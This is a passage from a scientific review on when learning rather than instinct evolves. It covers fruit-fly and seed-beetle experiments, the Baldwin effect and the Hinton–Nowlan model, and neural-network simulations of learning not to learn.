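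The constant c in the rule therefore has two parts. If a lifetime includes n lessons, c = c₀ + c₁n, where c₀ is the harm the genes do even if the animal learns nothing and c₁ is the harm from each lesson. Frequent change within a life then lowers q and also raises c, because the animal has to keep learning new lessons. Mery similarly concludes that learning could lose out where conditions change too often within a life.

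Nobody can yet give a value for c, though, because both costs appeared under hardship. The larvae suffered only when food was short, and the adults in the second experiment spent every night on plain agar with a little yeast, a diet chosen partly because trade-offs show up more readily under stress. Mery also counted eggs per cage without tracking deaths, so deaths could explain part of the drop in egg production. Still, the trade-off also appears in reverse. Flies that evolved to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse at learning.

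Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that learning can evolve even where the best choice never changes, although drawbacks like these should prevent it.

### Varying reliability and certainty together

The quinine experiment kept p at 0.5, so it could not show what happens when an inherited preference is a good guide. Dunlap and Stephens varied both quantities in a 30-generation experiment published in 2009.

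When flies choose where to lay eggs, a researcher can set p and q by deciding which eggs to keep and which fruit to put quinine on. Suppose she keeps the eggs laid on orange in nine generations out of ten and puts the quinine on a fruit chosen at random. Then p is 0.9, q is 0.5, and a fly does best with an inherited preference for orange. If she instead chooses at random in each generation which fruit's eggs to keep, and puts the quinine on the other fruit nine times out of ten, p is 0.5, q is 0.9, and a fly does best by learning.

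The flies evolved in the directions the rule predicts. Learning evolved where experience was reliable and the best action varied between generations, and an unlearned preference evolved where the best action was fixed and experience was a poor guide. Dunlap-Lehtilä, the Dunlap of the published paper, reports this interaction between the two variables in her thesis.

The experiments so far test only whether the flies evolve toward learning or toward instinct. A precise test of the rule would also locate the boundary between the conditions that favor each, which requires measuring c under the same conditions in which the flies evolve.

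### Prepared learning

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting drink if it made them ill, but not if a shock to the feet followed it. The rats connected sights and sounds more easily with shock than with illness. This was a problem for psychologists who thought learning was one general process that could link any signal to any outcome. The usual evolutionary explanation is that taste was a good guide to poison for the rats' ancestors, and sights and sounds were a good guide to injury. But nobody measured how reliable those signals were for ancestral rats, so the explanation is hard to check.

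Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested the theory in flies with a known evolutionary history. They paired quinine with an odor or a color and varied how reliable each signal was, in every combination. After 40 generations, flies from environments where odor was reliable learned better about odor than about color, and the reverse was true where color was reliable. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that the key variable was "the statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence."

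A small calculation shows why selection should produce this. Suppose odor points to the right dish 90% of the time and color 60% of the time. When a fly learns, it relies on odor with probability w and on color otherwise, so it chooses correctly with probability

0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.3w

A fly that relies on both cues equally is right 75% of the time. Each increase of 0.1 in w adds three percentage points, so selection pushes w towards 1. If color is the better guide, selection pushes w towards 0. If the two are equally reliable, w makes no difference, so no preparedness should evolve.

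In prepared learning, a fly inherits a tendency to use odor or color as a cue, and it learns from its own experience which odor or color to avoid. Evolution can hardwire the tendency because the same type of cue stays reliable over many generations, even if the bitter dish keeps changing.

The specificity of the flies' learning seems to conflict with results from the Basel flies. Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental Evolution of Olfactory Memory in Drosophila melanogaster*, retested those populations on an unfamiliar task after more than 100 generations. They paired one of two airborne chemicals with mechanical shaking, then let the flies choose between the two smells in a T-shaped maze. The selected flies were better than the control flies at avoiding the chemical paired with shaking, both 20 minutes after a single lesson and 24 hours after five spaced lessons. Three lessons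 in quick succession erased the difference at 20 minutes, much as long training had let the control flies catch up in the fruit task. In earlier tests, the selected flies had also responded to a bitter taste in apple or tomato.

Both results can be true, because selection in the two experiments acted on different things. The Basel flies evolved in complete darkness, so color could not help them, and nothing favored one sense over another. Their improvement carried over to a new odor and a new punishment, but that doesn't show whether they also learn better about colors. Mery and colleagues claim only that selection improved general processes of learning to avoid odors. Dunlap and Stephens made odor and color compete as sources of information, so a bias toward one of them was an advantage.

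The seven surviving selected populations may also have improved in different ways. Populations with better long-term memory, which takes hours to form and requires protein production, tended to have worse memory of a second lasting kind that forms sooner. The correlation between the two was −0.75 at generation 100 and −0.89 at generation 106. Mery and colleagues are cautious about this result because the populations did not differ significantly on either measure alone.

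### Learning can shelter harmful genes

The rule treats the reliability of experience as a condition for learning to evolve. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) looked at a consequence of reliability that the rule leaves out. When animals can adjust their behavior well, natural selection may stop removing harmful gene variants because the adjusted behavior hides their effects.

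The researchers worked with seed beetles, whose larvae grow inside beans. A mother helps her offspring by laying on beans that no other beetle has used, since larvae compete for the food inside. The researchers released females at one side of a dish, and the females had to pass 35 beans that each held two to four eggs of a rival species to reach a patch of about 35 clean beans on the far side. Each female made five runs of ten minutes. Before every run she spent about a minute with five clean beans, five beans that each carried more than ten eggs, or no beans at all. The clean beans were a reliable cue, because clean beans lay ahead, while the heavily infested beans were misleading. In total, the researchers collected 66,000 observations of 660 females.

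Females with the reliable cue learned the location of the clean beans faster and placed their eggs better, and their larvae survived better. Reliable information improved the mothers' choices, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from remembering the location. A female that has just seen clean beans may hold out for more of them, while one that has seen a bean with ten eggs on it may accept a bean with three. Caddy and colleagues predicted this effect.

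To measure selection against harmful genes, they compared inbred larvae with outcrossed ones. Many harmful gene versions do little damage when an animal inherits a working copy from its other parent. Inbreeding exposes them, because both parents pass on the same faulty copy. The strength of selection at a given level of competition is

s = 1 − v_I/v_O

where v_I and v_O are the survival rates of inbred and outcrossed larvae. With invented numbers, if 60% of inbred and 80% of outcrossed larvae survive in crowded beans, s is 0.25. If the rates in clean beans are 81% and 90%, s falls to 0.1. A mother that finds clean beans therefore protects her weaker offspring most.

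Inbred mothers also tended to give poorer care, so both their offspring's own genes and their mother's choices put the offspring at a disadvantage. Reliable cues narrowed the gap in care between inbred and outcrossed mothers. Together, these effects made selection about 30% weaker when females had accurate information.

Weaker selection (a smaller s) lets harmful genes accumulate. In the textbook model, a gene version that harms only individuals with two copies settles at a frequency of √(u/s), where u is the mutation rate, so a 30% drop in s raises that frequency by about 20%. Caddy and colleagues put their own estimates into a more detailed model and infer that populations living only in predictable environments could build up a hidden burden of harmful genes, then do badly if the environment became unpredictable. They calculated this accumulation from a measured effect and didn't test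 it by breeding beetles for many generations.

The result complicates how the rule accounts for the harm of learning, because part of that harm may appear generations later and affect a whole population rather than the individuals that learn. An experiment that compares learners with non-learners in a single generation would miss it.

### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one species of fruit fly, but learning also responds to direct selection in a parasitic wasp. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes wasps that laid eggs on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, each wasp chose between the two colors, and only those that chose the color on which they had laid eggs could breed. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. Because the experimenters selected directly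 for learning, the study shows that learning ability varies heritably but doesn't test whether it evolves under the conditions the theory specifies.

Selection doesn't always improve learning. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, researchers bred only from flies that chose an odor paired with sugar both immediately after training and four hours later. Over ten generations, the selected flies learned about as well as the controls, but their climbing changed. Ten generations may have been too few, since the Basel flies took about fifteen to show a steady difference. Still, a population may lack suitable genetic variation, or selection on one behavior may change another.

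The tasks are also narrow. In the main fly experiments, flies choose between two places to lay eggs, with quinine as the warning. None of these experiments varied the number of situations an animal must handle, so they don't test Dridi and Lehmann's complexity argument. They also provide little evidence about learning that takes weeks, such as song, or about learning from others.

Mery and colleagues think the Basel flies' improvement probably came from genetic variation already present in the wild population. The experiments therefore show selection strengthening an existing ability to learn, not how learning first arose in animals that had none. A hundred generations is also too short to show whether the costs would last, or whether flies could eventually evolve to learn well without being stunted as larvae. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability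 and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that biologists know little about how the genes for learning relate to other traits that matter for survival.

Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, as it explains on Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition* page. The laboratory is still analyzing the data.

Evidence from wild populations could fill some of these gaps, but so far it is weak. Mery cites studies in which related species, or populations of one species, differ in learning in ways that fit their surroundings, such as sticklebacks from different habitats and food-storing birds of the crow family. He cautions that these studies compare the outcomes of evolution without observing the process, that the animals may differ because of their ancestry, and that researchers have often measured different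 behaviors in different species. Results can be mixed even for closely related species. The fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia*, which specializes on one fruit, differs in learning from its relative *Drosophila simulans*, but how it differs depends on the stimulus.

It is also unclear how much flies use learning outside the laboratory. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) gave flies a good-tasting food with one fruit odor and an unpalatable one with another, then released them in a large greenhouse with scented traps. Flies that had eaten good apple-flavored food and bad orange-flavored food were more likely to go to the smell of apple than flies with the opposite experience. So flies can use what they have learned while flying freely among many distractions. Zrelec and colleagues still say that little is known about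 how much animals rely on learning in nature, especially short-lived insects that live alone. The two quantities in the rule are no easier to measure in the wild, because someone would have to record which choice was best in many successive generations of flies and how often a fly's own experience pointed to it.

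## Can a learned behavior become an instinct over generations?

Learning does not alter the genes an animal passes on, but it can change which genes spread. In principle, a behavior that every generation once had to learn can therefore become inherited. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect.

### From a learned skill to an inherited one

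Suppose some birds colonize an island where the main food is a nut with a hard shell. They have no instinct for opening it, but some of them learn how by trial and error. Those birds survive, which keeps the population going long enough for selection to act on it. The survivors differ genetically, so some peck at hard objects a little more readily and others tend to strike along the seam. These tendencies would be useless in a bird that never opened a nut, but they save a learner days of hunger, so they spread. Later generations need fifty attempts instead of five hundred, then five, and eventually a bird might open a nut on its first try.

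Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, divide this process into two transitions. Animals that can learn or adjust do better and spread, and then the genes adapt to the behavior they have learned. Genetic assimilation, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, is narrower. It means that an inherited trait replaces one that animals used to learn or develop in response to their surroundings. The Baldwin effect can therefore happen without assimilation, if genes come to support a behavior that animals still have to learn. (Transformers sometimes lose in-context learning when training runs long, which may or may not be a comparable replacement.)

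In archer fish, which shoot down insects with jets of water, evolution may have supported a learned behavior without replacing it with an instinct. Young fish learn the technique by watching others. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, suggest that the fish may first have learned to target insects above the surface, and that their eyes then evolved to see such insects accurately from under water.

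The same distinction matters for killer whales, whose populations specialize in different prey and pass on their diets by social learning. The populations also differ in genes linked to digestion, which *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias* (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2020) cites as evidence of genetic assimilation. These genes help a whale digest its diet, but they don't show that a young whale would know what to hunt without its elders. Dairy farming likewise favored genes that let human adults digest milk, but people still have to learn how to farm dairy.

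Santos and colleagues say there is no clear empirical case of the Baldwin effect, more than a century after Baldwin proposed it. They reject one candidate, a population of dark-eyed juncos that settled in coastal California with the help of a flexible breeding season, because nobody has shown that the new breeding season became inherited. Most of the debate has therefore been about models.

### Twenty genes and a needle in a haystack

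The best-known model is a computer simulation in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements brings any benefit. An organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so selection can't favor any organism over the others until one gets all 20 right.

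Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. Version 1 sets the connection correctly, version 0 sets it incorrectly, and version ? leaves it open. In each trial an organism sets its open connections at random, and it stops when every connection is correct. An organism with even one 0 can never reach that arrangement.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the numbers. There are 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials, and at the start a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are open. An organism that succeeds on trial i has fitness

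F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

An organism born with the right arrangement scores 20, one that finds it halfway through its life scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Each offspring inherits a mixture of its two parents' genes but nothing they learned.

In the first generation, only about three organisms in the thousand have no 0 (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). A typical one of these has 13 open genes, so it has 8,192 arrangements to search and about a one-in-nine chance of finding the right one. That is enough for selection to start, because an early success brings up to 20 times as many offspring as failure. The table uses Harvey's figures for an organism with no wrong genes. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much fitness rises when one more open gene becomes correct.

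| Open genes | Expected fitness | Gain from closing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.57 | 35% |
| 10 | 7.87 | 48% |
| 9 | 11.65 | 31% |
| 5 | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Learning turns a single spike in the fitness landscape into a slope. Hinton and Nowlan compare the resulting search to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

The wrong versions disappeared within about 20 generations, according to the summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). The open genes persisted, settling at about 45%, with the correct ones at 55%. *How to Shift Bias* reports that average fitness after 50 generations was about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

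### Why some genes stayed open

Hinton and Nowlan's explanation is that selection hardly acts on the last few open genes, because an organism can find the right setting of a few switches in a handful of trials. The bottom rows of the table support this. But the 45% figure doesn't fit, because 45% of 20 genes is nine, and an organism with nine open genes still gains 31% by closing another. Harvey could not reproduce the figure. In his 20 runs of 500 generations, between 6% and 20% of genes stayed open, or about one to four per organism. He suspects a quirk in the original program, or a graph that Hinton and Nowlan drew by hand as a loose illustration.

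Weak selection is only part of Harvey's explanation for why some genes stay open. The first organism to succeed has so many offspring that within about ten generations half or more of all the genes in the population descend from it. Any gene that was open in that organism spreads along with its correct ones. Because the population is finite, the share of each version then changes randomly from one generation to the next until only one version is left. Biologists call this random change genetic drift.

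Selection for the correct version of the last gene is so weak that drift can overcome it in a small population. If half of 1,000 organisms have the correct version and half have the open one, the standard formula for drift gives the open version about a 13% chance of taking over, despite its 0.2% disadvantage. In a population of 10,000, it has almost no chance.

*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) points out that studies of this model have mostly tracked how common each version of a gene becomes, although Baldwin's idea concerns whether the whole behavior becomes inherited. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, about 90% of the genes were correct by the end, but at least one gene was open in every organism, so none could be born with the right arrangement.

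### Does evolution need learning to find the needle?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if an organism had all 20 genes right, mating would break up the combination, and on average fewer than one of its offspring would have all 20 right.

Santos and colleagues found that the perfect combination of genes can spread even without learning. In the simulation, an offspring takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, with the cut at a random point. If the cut comes near the end, the imperfect partner contributes only a few genes, which may well be right. Averaged over all cuts, a perfect organism and a random partner have a perfect offspring about one time in 19. A perfect organism's fitness of 20 gives it about 40 matings, so it leaves about two perfect offspring, and its descendants multiply.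 The perfect combination took over in 14 of 100 runs, each with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn and lasting 150 generations.

At that size, populations of learners still solved the problem far more reliably. But a population of 100,000 without learning took 28 generations on average, about as long as the learners. A thousand learners with a thousand trials each make up to a million tests per generation, so by this reckoning one extra organism is worth about ten learning trials. The advantage of learning also depends on the settings. With 30 genes instead of 20 and the same 1,000 trials, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. Santos and colleagues conclude that the simulation shows how the Baldwin effect could happen, but that the problem can be solved without it.

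### Learning as a shield

Learning can also slow the evolution of an instinct, because selection acts on what animals do, and learning can make animals with different genes do nearly the same thing. Suppose one fly's inherited preference leads it to lay 60% of its eggs on the right fruit, and another's leads it to lay 80% there. Without learning, the second fly has a 33% advantage. If both learn, and learning corrects three quarters of their mistakes, they lay 90% and 95% of their eggs there, and the advantage falls below 6%. Good information shielded harmful genes from selection in much the same way in the seed beetles.

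Laland and colleagues describe an emerging consensus on when learning speeds up or slows down genetic evolution. Learning typically slows evolution when a single behavior remains the best and each step toward it improves fitness, because selection could reach that behavior without learning. It typically speeds evolution up when conditions change, or when a population can get stuck on a behavior that is better than similar ones but not the best.

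Cooperation can also shield genes from selection. Houghton replaced learning in the 20-gene model with groups of four, which succeed if, for each gene, at least one member has the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16, then slowly, because groups whose members have 16 already succeed 97% of the time. When he also favored individuals with all 20 correct genes, the average rose quickly to 20.

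### Orange, pineapple and the chance to learn

Mery and Kawecki tested both effects in fruit flies. They used the Basel stock and the nine-hour egg-laying routine from their quinine experiment, but the favored fruit never changed. In two regimes they always bred from eggs laid on orange, and in the other two from eggs laid on pineapple. In one regime of each pair, the flies could also learn which fruit to choose, because the other fruit contained quinine for the first three hours. They started with eight lines per regime, plus control lines for which the favored fruit alternated, and continued for 47 generations. They measured inherited preference in flies that had not been exposed to quinine in the test.

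| Favored fruit | Chance to learn | Inherited preference | Learning ability by generation 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | No | Moved strongly toward orange | No detectable change |
| Orange | Yes | Moved less toward orange | Improved |
| Pineapple | No | Barely moved | No detectable change |
| Pineapple | Yes | Moved toward pineapple | Improved |

The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an inherited preference for orange and sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. At generation 46, the pineapple lines without a chance to learn still laid 41–43% on pineapple, while those that could learn laid 45–52%. Only four lines of each kind survived the insecticide accident, and the difference at generation 46 is significant only if the analysis includes eggs from the middle three hours as well as the last three. At generation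 23, with all eight lines, the difference was significant with eggs from the last three hours alone.

Learning ability evolved in the flies even though the best fruit was the same in every generation, contrary to the usual view that constant conditions favor instinct. An earlier model by the biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted that learning would be favored as long as the inherited preference fell short of the best one, and the flies' preference fell well short. In terms of the reliability-and-certainty rule, a perfect instinct would have been right every time, but no fly had one to inherit, so learning only had to do better than the mediocre preferences that the flies did have. Papaj's argument also implies that the advantage of learning disappears once the instinct is good enough.

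The opposite effects of learning on the two fruits are harder to explain. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning might help some flies more than others. Learning hides genetic differences if it most helps flies with a weak inherited preference, as in the example above, and magnifies them if it most helps flies with a strong one. If learning raised the two flies in that example from 60% to 65% and from 80% to 95%, the better fly's advantage would grow from 33% to 46%. Pineapple lines that learned better tended to have a stronger inherited preference for pineapple, but the correlation fell just short of significance.

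Another possible explanation is that flies tend to lay eggs where others have laid. A rare fly that prefers pineapple may follow the others to orange, so selection can't act on its preference until the others learn to avoid orange. Neither explanation easily accounts for one test result. The pineapple lines learned to avoid pineapple but showed no lasting response to quinine on orange, even though they had been trained with it in every generation. Mery and Kawecki answer that a response in a few flies would be too small to detect but could still affect selection, or that the response was stronger early in the experiment.

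The experiment shows that a chance to learn changes how an inherited preference evolves, and that the direction of the change can differ even between populations from the same stock. It doesn't show a learned behavior turning into an instinct, because the original flies had no detectable ability to learn this task.

### When an instinct fully replaces learning

An instinct can completely replace learning only if learning has a lasting disadvantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's model the only disadvantage is lost time, which becomes trivial once few genes are left open to learning. Real animals may face a greater disadvantage, as the Basel flies did when they laid fewer eggs after daily training.

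The size of the disadvantage also determines how long the best behavior must stay the same for the instinct to replace learning. If learners leave 10% fewer offspring than animals with the instinct, the instinct needs about 87 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%. It needs about 910 generations with a 1% disadvantage, and about 4,600 with the 0.2% disadvantage from the last open gene. If the best behavior changes sooner, the replacement stops partway, and the animals that kept the ability to learn are better off.

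Selection can therefore make some parts of a behavior innate while others remain learned. Morgan and colleagues simulated 1,000 organisms that each acquired ten elements of a behavior, either by inheritance, which always succeeded, or by learning, which succeeded with some probability. The elements that became innate were mostly those that were hard to learn, mattered most to fitness, or were needed for other elements. The paper gives the example of nardoo, a seed that the Yandruwandha people of Australia soak before eating because it is otherwise poisonous. An easy step that adds little to fitness can remain learned indefinitely.

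Learning from others further weakens selection for instinct. When Morgan and colleagues made an element easier to learn the more common it was, genetic change slowed and sometimes reversed. A skill that everyone around you has is easy to pick up, so an inherited version adds little, and mutation can wear it away.

Finally, the population must have suitable genetic variants, or be likely to produce them. Mery and Kawecki suspect that their flies could not lay much more than about 60% of their eggs on pineapple, perhaps because their senses are limited or they avoid crowded dishes. If so, selection in those cages would never have produced a perfect instinct, and learning would always have remained useful.

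## What do simulated learners show about when not to learn?

Simulations can test hundreds of sets of conditions, while an experiment that breeds flies for dozens of generations can test only a few. They can also vary things that are hard to vary in flies, such as how long an animal lives and how hard its task is to learn. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) used simulations to study Stephens's question of when learning is worthwhile. They trained small neural networks to make choices. Some conditions produced networks that learn from experience, while others produced networks that always make the same choice.

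### One safe arm and one risky arm

The main task is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine. In its lifetime, an agent makes T pulls, each on one of two levers, called arms. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm has an average payoff μ, which the program draws at the start of each life from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. The payoffs from single pulls of the risky arm vary randomly around μ, with standard deviation σ_l.

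A larger σ_p makes lives differ more, so an inherited choice is wrong more often. A larger σ_l makes the risky arm harder to judge, and Lange and Sprekeler use it to represent task difficulty. The best inherited choice is always the safe arm, because the risky one loses 1 per pull on average. The safe arm is better in 84% of lives when σ_p = 1 and in about 98% when σ_p = 0.5.

Lange and Sprekeler calculate how many times an agent should try the risky arm before it settles on one arm for the rest of its life:

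n* = argmax over n of { −n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)] }

The n trial pulls lose 1 each on average. The agent then spends its remaining T − n pulls on the risky arm if its estimate of the arm's average payoff, μ̂, is above zero. Otherwise it takes the safe arm and earns nothing more. The estimate combines the inherited expectation of −1 with the payoffs the agent has seen, and the payoffs count for more as their number grows. If n* is 0, the agent does best never to try the risky arm, and so not to learn.

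Without noise (σ_l = 0), one pull reveals μ exactly, and the expected total is

−1 + (T − 1) · E[max(μ, 0)]

The last term is the average of μ over all lives, with negative values counted as zero because the agent then goes back to the safe arm. For σ_p = 1 it is about 0.083. With T = 100, a single trial pull loses 1 on average and the remaining pulls gain 99 × 0.083 ≈ 8.2, so the agent should explore even though the risky arm is worse in most lives. For σ_p = 0.5 the term is only about 0.0042, so exploring in a life of 100 pulls gains 0.42 and loses 1. Exploring is then worthwhile only if a life lasts about 237 pulls or more.

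### A sharp boundary

Noise can make learning not worthwhile even when lives differ a great deal. With σ_p = 1 and σ_l = 2, after one trial pull the agent should believe that the risky arm is better than nothing only if the reward was above 4. After four pulls, the average reward has to be above 1. In a life of 100 pulls, the best number of trials is two if σ_l = 1, but zero if σ_l = 2.

The best number of trials also changes abruptly. With σ_p = 1 and σ_l = 2, the formula gives zero trials for a life of 163 pulls and four for a life of 164. The table shows the expected total for 164 pulls.

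| Trial pulls of the risky arm | Expected total over the life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | −2.4 |

Exploring a little is worse than either not exploring or exploring enough, because one or two noisy trials reduce the agent's reward and seldom give it enough information to change its choice. A search that improves an agent in small steps can therefore get stuck at zero trials even when four would be slightly better.

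The formula somewhat understates the value of learning because it fixes the number of trials in advance. A real learner could give up after a terrible first pull, and that option would make learning worthwhile in somewhat shorter lives.

### Networks that learned not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler tested whether training would produce these strategies in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every pull, the network received its previous choice, the previous payoff and the time. Its weights changed only in the outer loop of training and stayed fixed during each life, the inner loop. The network therefore stored anything it learned about its current risky arm in its activations, as a transformer does when it learns in context. Researchers call this arrangement meta-learning.

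They trained networks at many combinations of σ_p and σ_l and at several lifetimes, then tested them on bandits whose risky arm was always worse, so that every pull of it counted as exploration. The results matched the calculation. Networks explored where the formula favors exploration and otherwise always chose the safe arm, and longer lifetimes widened the range of conditions in which they explored. Where learning isn't worthwhile, networks kept choosing the safe arm even when the risky arm was better.

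Near the boundary between conditions that favor learning and conditions that favor instinct, whether a network learned depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights under one set of conditions where learning was slightly better, with lives of 100 pulls. Some of the networks never pulled the risky arm, while the others explored and learned. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence about which strategy the conditions favor near the boundary.

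The training method may also affect the result. Lange and Sprekeler gave the networks a bonus for random choices to keep them exploring early in training, then gradually reduced it. They found this important for training, and they say it may partly explain why all the networks behaved randomly at first and later separated into two kinds.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learning makes it easier to study new environments. Researchers only have to change the simulated world and train again, whereas with a traditional model they would have to design a new optimal agent by hand.

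### Too slow to learn within a life

The bandit is simple enough to solve on paper, so Lange and Sprekeler also tried a small maze, a 6 × 6 grid with three rewards that the agent could find only by walking into them. The smallest reward was in the same place in every life. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, but neither moved during a life. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the starting corner and could set out again.

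Agents trained with short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Agents trained with longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained with the longest lives searched for the largest. Once they had found it, they returned to it by a shorter route than the one they had taken while exploring. If too little time remained to reach it again, they switched to the small reward nearby.

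The agents did worse when their lives were much shorter or longer than the ones they had trained on. An agent adapted to one length of life doesn't simply explore more when it gets more time. Lange and Sprekeler warn that this could matter for robots, because engineers who want a robot to adapt quickly would train it on short episodes, which favor agents that explore too little to find the best solution.

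Hardwiring a behavior can be better than learning it when the same behavior is right in nearly every life, as the safe arm is when σ_p is small. The maze shows that hardwiring can also be better when the right behavior varies but would take too long to discover. A short-lived agent does better with a fixed route to the smallest reward than by searching for the largest. An innate behavior therefore doesn't prove that an animal's ancestors lived in constant conditions. Their conditions may have differed widely from one life to the next, with lives too short for the animals to find out how.

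### A longer life does not always favor faster learning

These results suggest that long-lived animals should invest more in learning. Biologists have often argued the same, since a long life leaves more time to benefit from a brain that uses a lot of energy. But some insects, spiders and octopuses learn well despite short lives. Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, offer an explanation that separates whether an animal learns from how fast it learns.

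In one simulation, foragers could eat an easy, poor food without practice. Two richer foods took so long to handle that a forager couldn't at first finish one in a day, but practice shortened the handling time. A gene for faster learning reduced the practice needed, but it also reduced the number of offspring in proportion to the speed it gave. Investment in learning speed rose sharply once a season was just long enough for foragers to master one of the richer foods and benefit from it. Investment fell in longer seasons because slower learners also had time to master the food, and losing a few days mattered less. It peaked again at the season length that made the other rich food worth mastering, then fell.

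Liedtke and Fromhage's results were also unpredictable near the boundary. At season lengths of 16 and 118 days, some simulated populations evolved fast learning and others evolved hardly any learning. Some populations contained both kinds of learners, with slow learners eating the easy food and fast learners eating the richer food.

In the simulations of *The importance of life history and population regulation*, longer lives also led to more individual learning and less copying of others, partly because animals had more time to make up for the penalty for learning on their own. The effect largely disappeared when the penalty was 1% instead of 5%.

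### Foragers with evolving brains

Lange and Sprekeler used gradient descent as their outer loop. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) instead simulated an evolving population of 1,000 foragers. Each forager inherits a ten-node network that predicts how good a food is from a cue such as its color. The cues lie on a circle, and quality forms a bell-shaped peak around one point on it. The peak occasionally moves between generations but never within a forager's lifetime.

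A forager lives for 500 time steps. It can spend some at the start on learning, and in each of these it tries a random food and compares the food's quality with its own prediction. The difference adjusts the four connections that lead to the network's output:

Δw = L(Q − Q_p)x

Here Q is the true quality, Q_p the predicted quality, x the activity of the node that feeds the connection, and L an inherited learning rate. In the remaining steps, the forager eats the best-looking of five foods. The only downside of learning is that it takes time away from eating. Offspring inherit the original connections, the learning rate and the length of the learning period, with occasional mutations, but not what their parent learned.

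Kozielska and Weissing moved the peak every generation, every 10 generations or every 100, and by small, medium or large distances. When it moved a long way every generation, foragers that couldn't learn obtained only about 41% of the best food quality available, no more than they would have by choosing at random. When it moved a short way every 100 generations, their food was almost as good as the learners', because evolution could keep up with the change (genetic tracking). They also collected more food in total, since they spent no time learning.

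When the length of the learning period could evolve too, learning persisted across a broad range of conditions. Populations mostly lost it when the peak moved rarely and only a little. Learning was less likely to persist when foragers lived for 50 steps, since each learning step was then 2% of a forager's life. The foragers that still learned spent fewer steps on learning but a larger share of their lives.

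Surprisingly, the rate and size of change hardly affected how the foragers learned once learning had evolved. They typically learned for about 17 steps when the peak moved in every generation, and for a similar number when change was slower. The learning rate was close to 0.5 in all these populations. In earlier models, including Eliassen and colleagues' foraging model, the best learning rate depended on how conditions changed. The results may differ because Kozielska and Weissing's peak stays still during a forager's life, so the forager has to find it only once, and how far it moved before the forager's birth makes little difference. Kozielska and Weissing suggest that having more connections to adjust may also contribute.

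Learning evolved less easily when only a narrow range of cues signaled good food, even though choosing well mattered more. The researchers had expected the opposite. A forager that samples at random in this setting mostly tries worthless food, so it learns little about which cues signal the best food. Only about one cue in five signals food with more than a tenth of the top quality, compared with about one in two in the standard setting. As with the noisy bandit, learning can be too slow to be worthwhile in the situations where knowledge would be most valuable.

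The simulations show more about how learning survives than about how it begins. Learning brings no benefit in a population of random networks, so the learning period could shrink to nothing before the networks were good enough to use it. To avoid this, Kozielska and Weissing fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. Some populations later lost learning and then evolved it again, though.

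*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, the follow-up by Chisausky, Daras and colleagues (2025), adds social learning from the previous generation. Inborn behavior evolved in constant environments, individual learning in highly variable ones, and a mixture of individual and social learning in between, but repeated runs of the same simulation could end with different strategies.

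### Plasticity that selection removes when it can

In Hinton and Nowlan's 20-gene model the best behavior never changed. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, adds a probability ψ that one element of the target flips in each generation. An inherited gene at that position is then wrong, while an open gene still lets its owner find the new setting by trial and error. For an organism with q open genes out of L and no wrong ones, the benefit of leaving one more gene open is

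(ψ/L) · (F(q + 1) − 1)

where F is the expected fitness of a learner and 1 is the fitness of an organism that never finds the target. If ψ is zero, so is the benefit, and selection removes open genes. With 20 genes, 1,000 trials and no copying, opening the first gene becomes worthwhile when the target changes about once in 50 generations. Going from five open genes to six requires a change almost every other generation.

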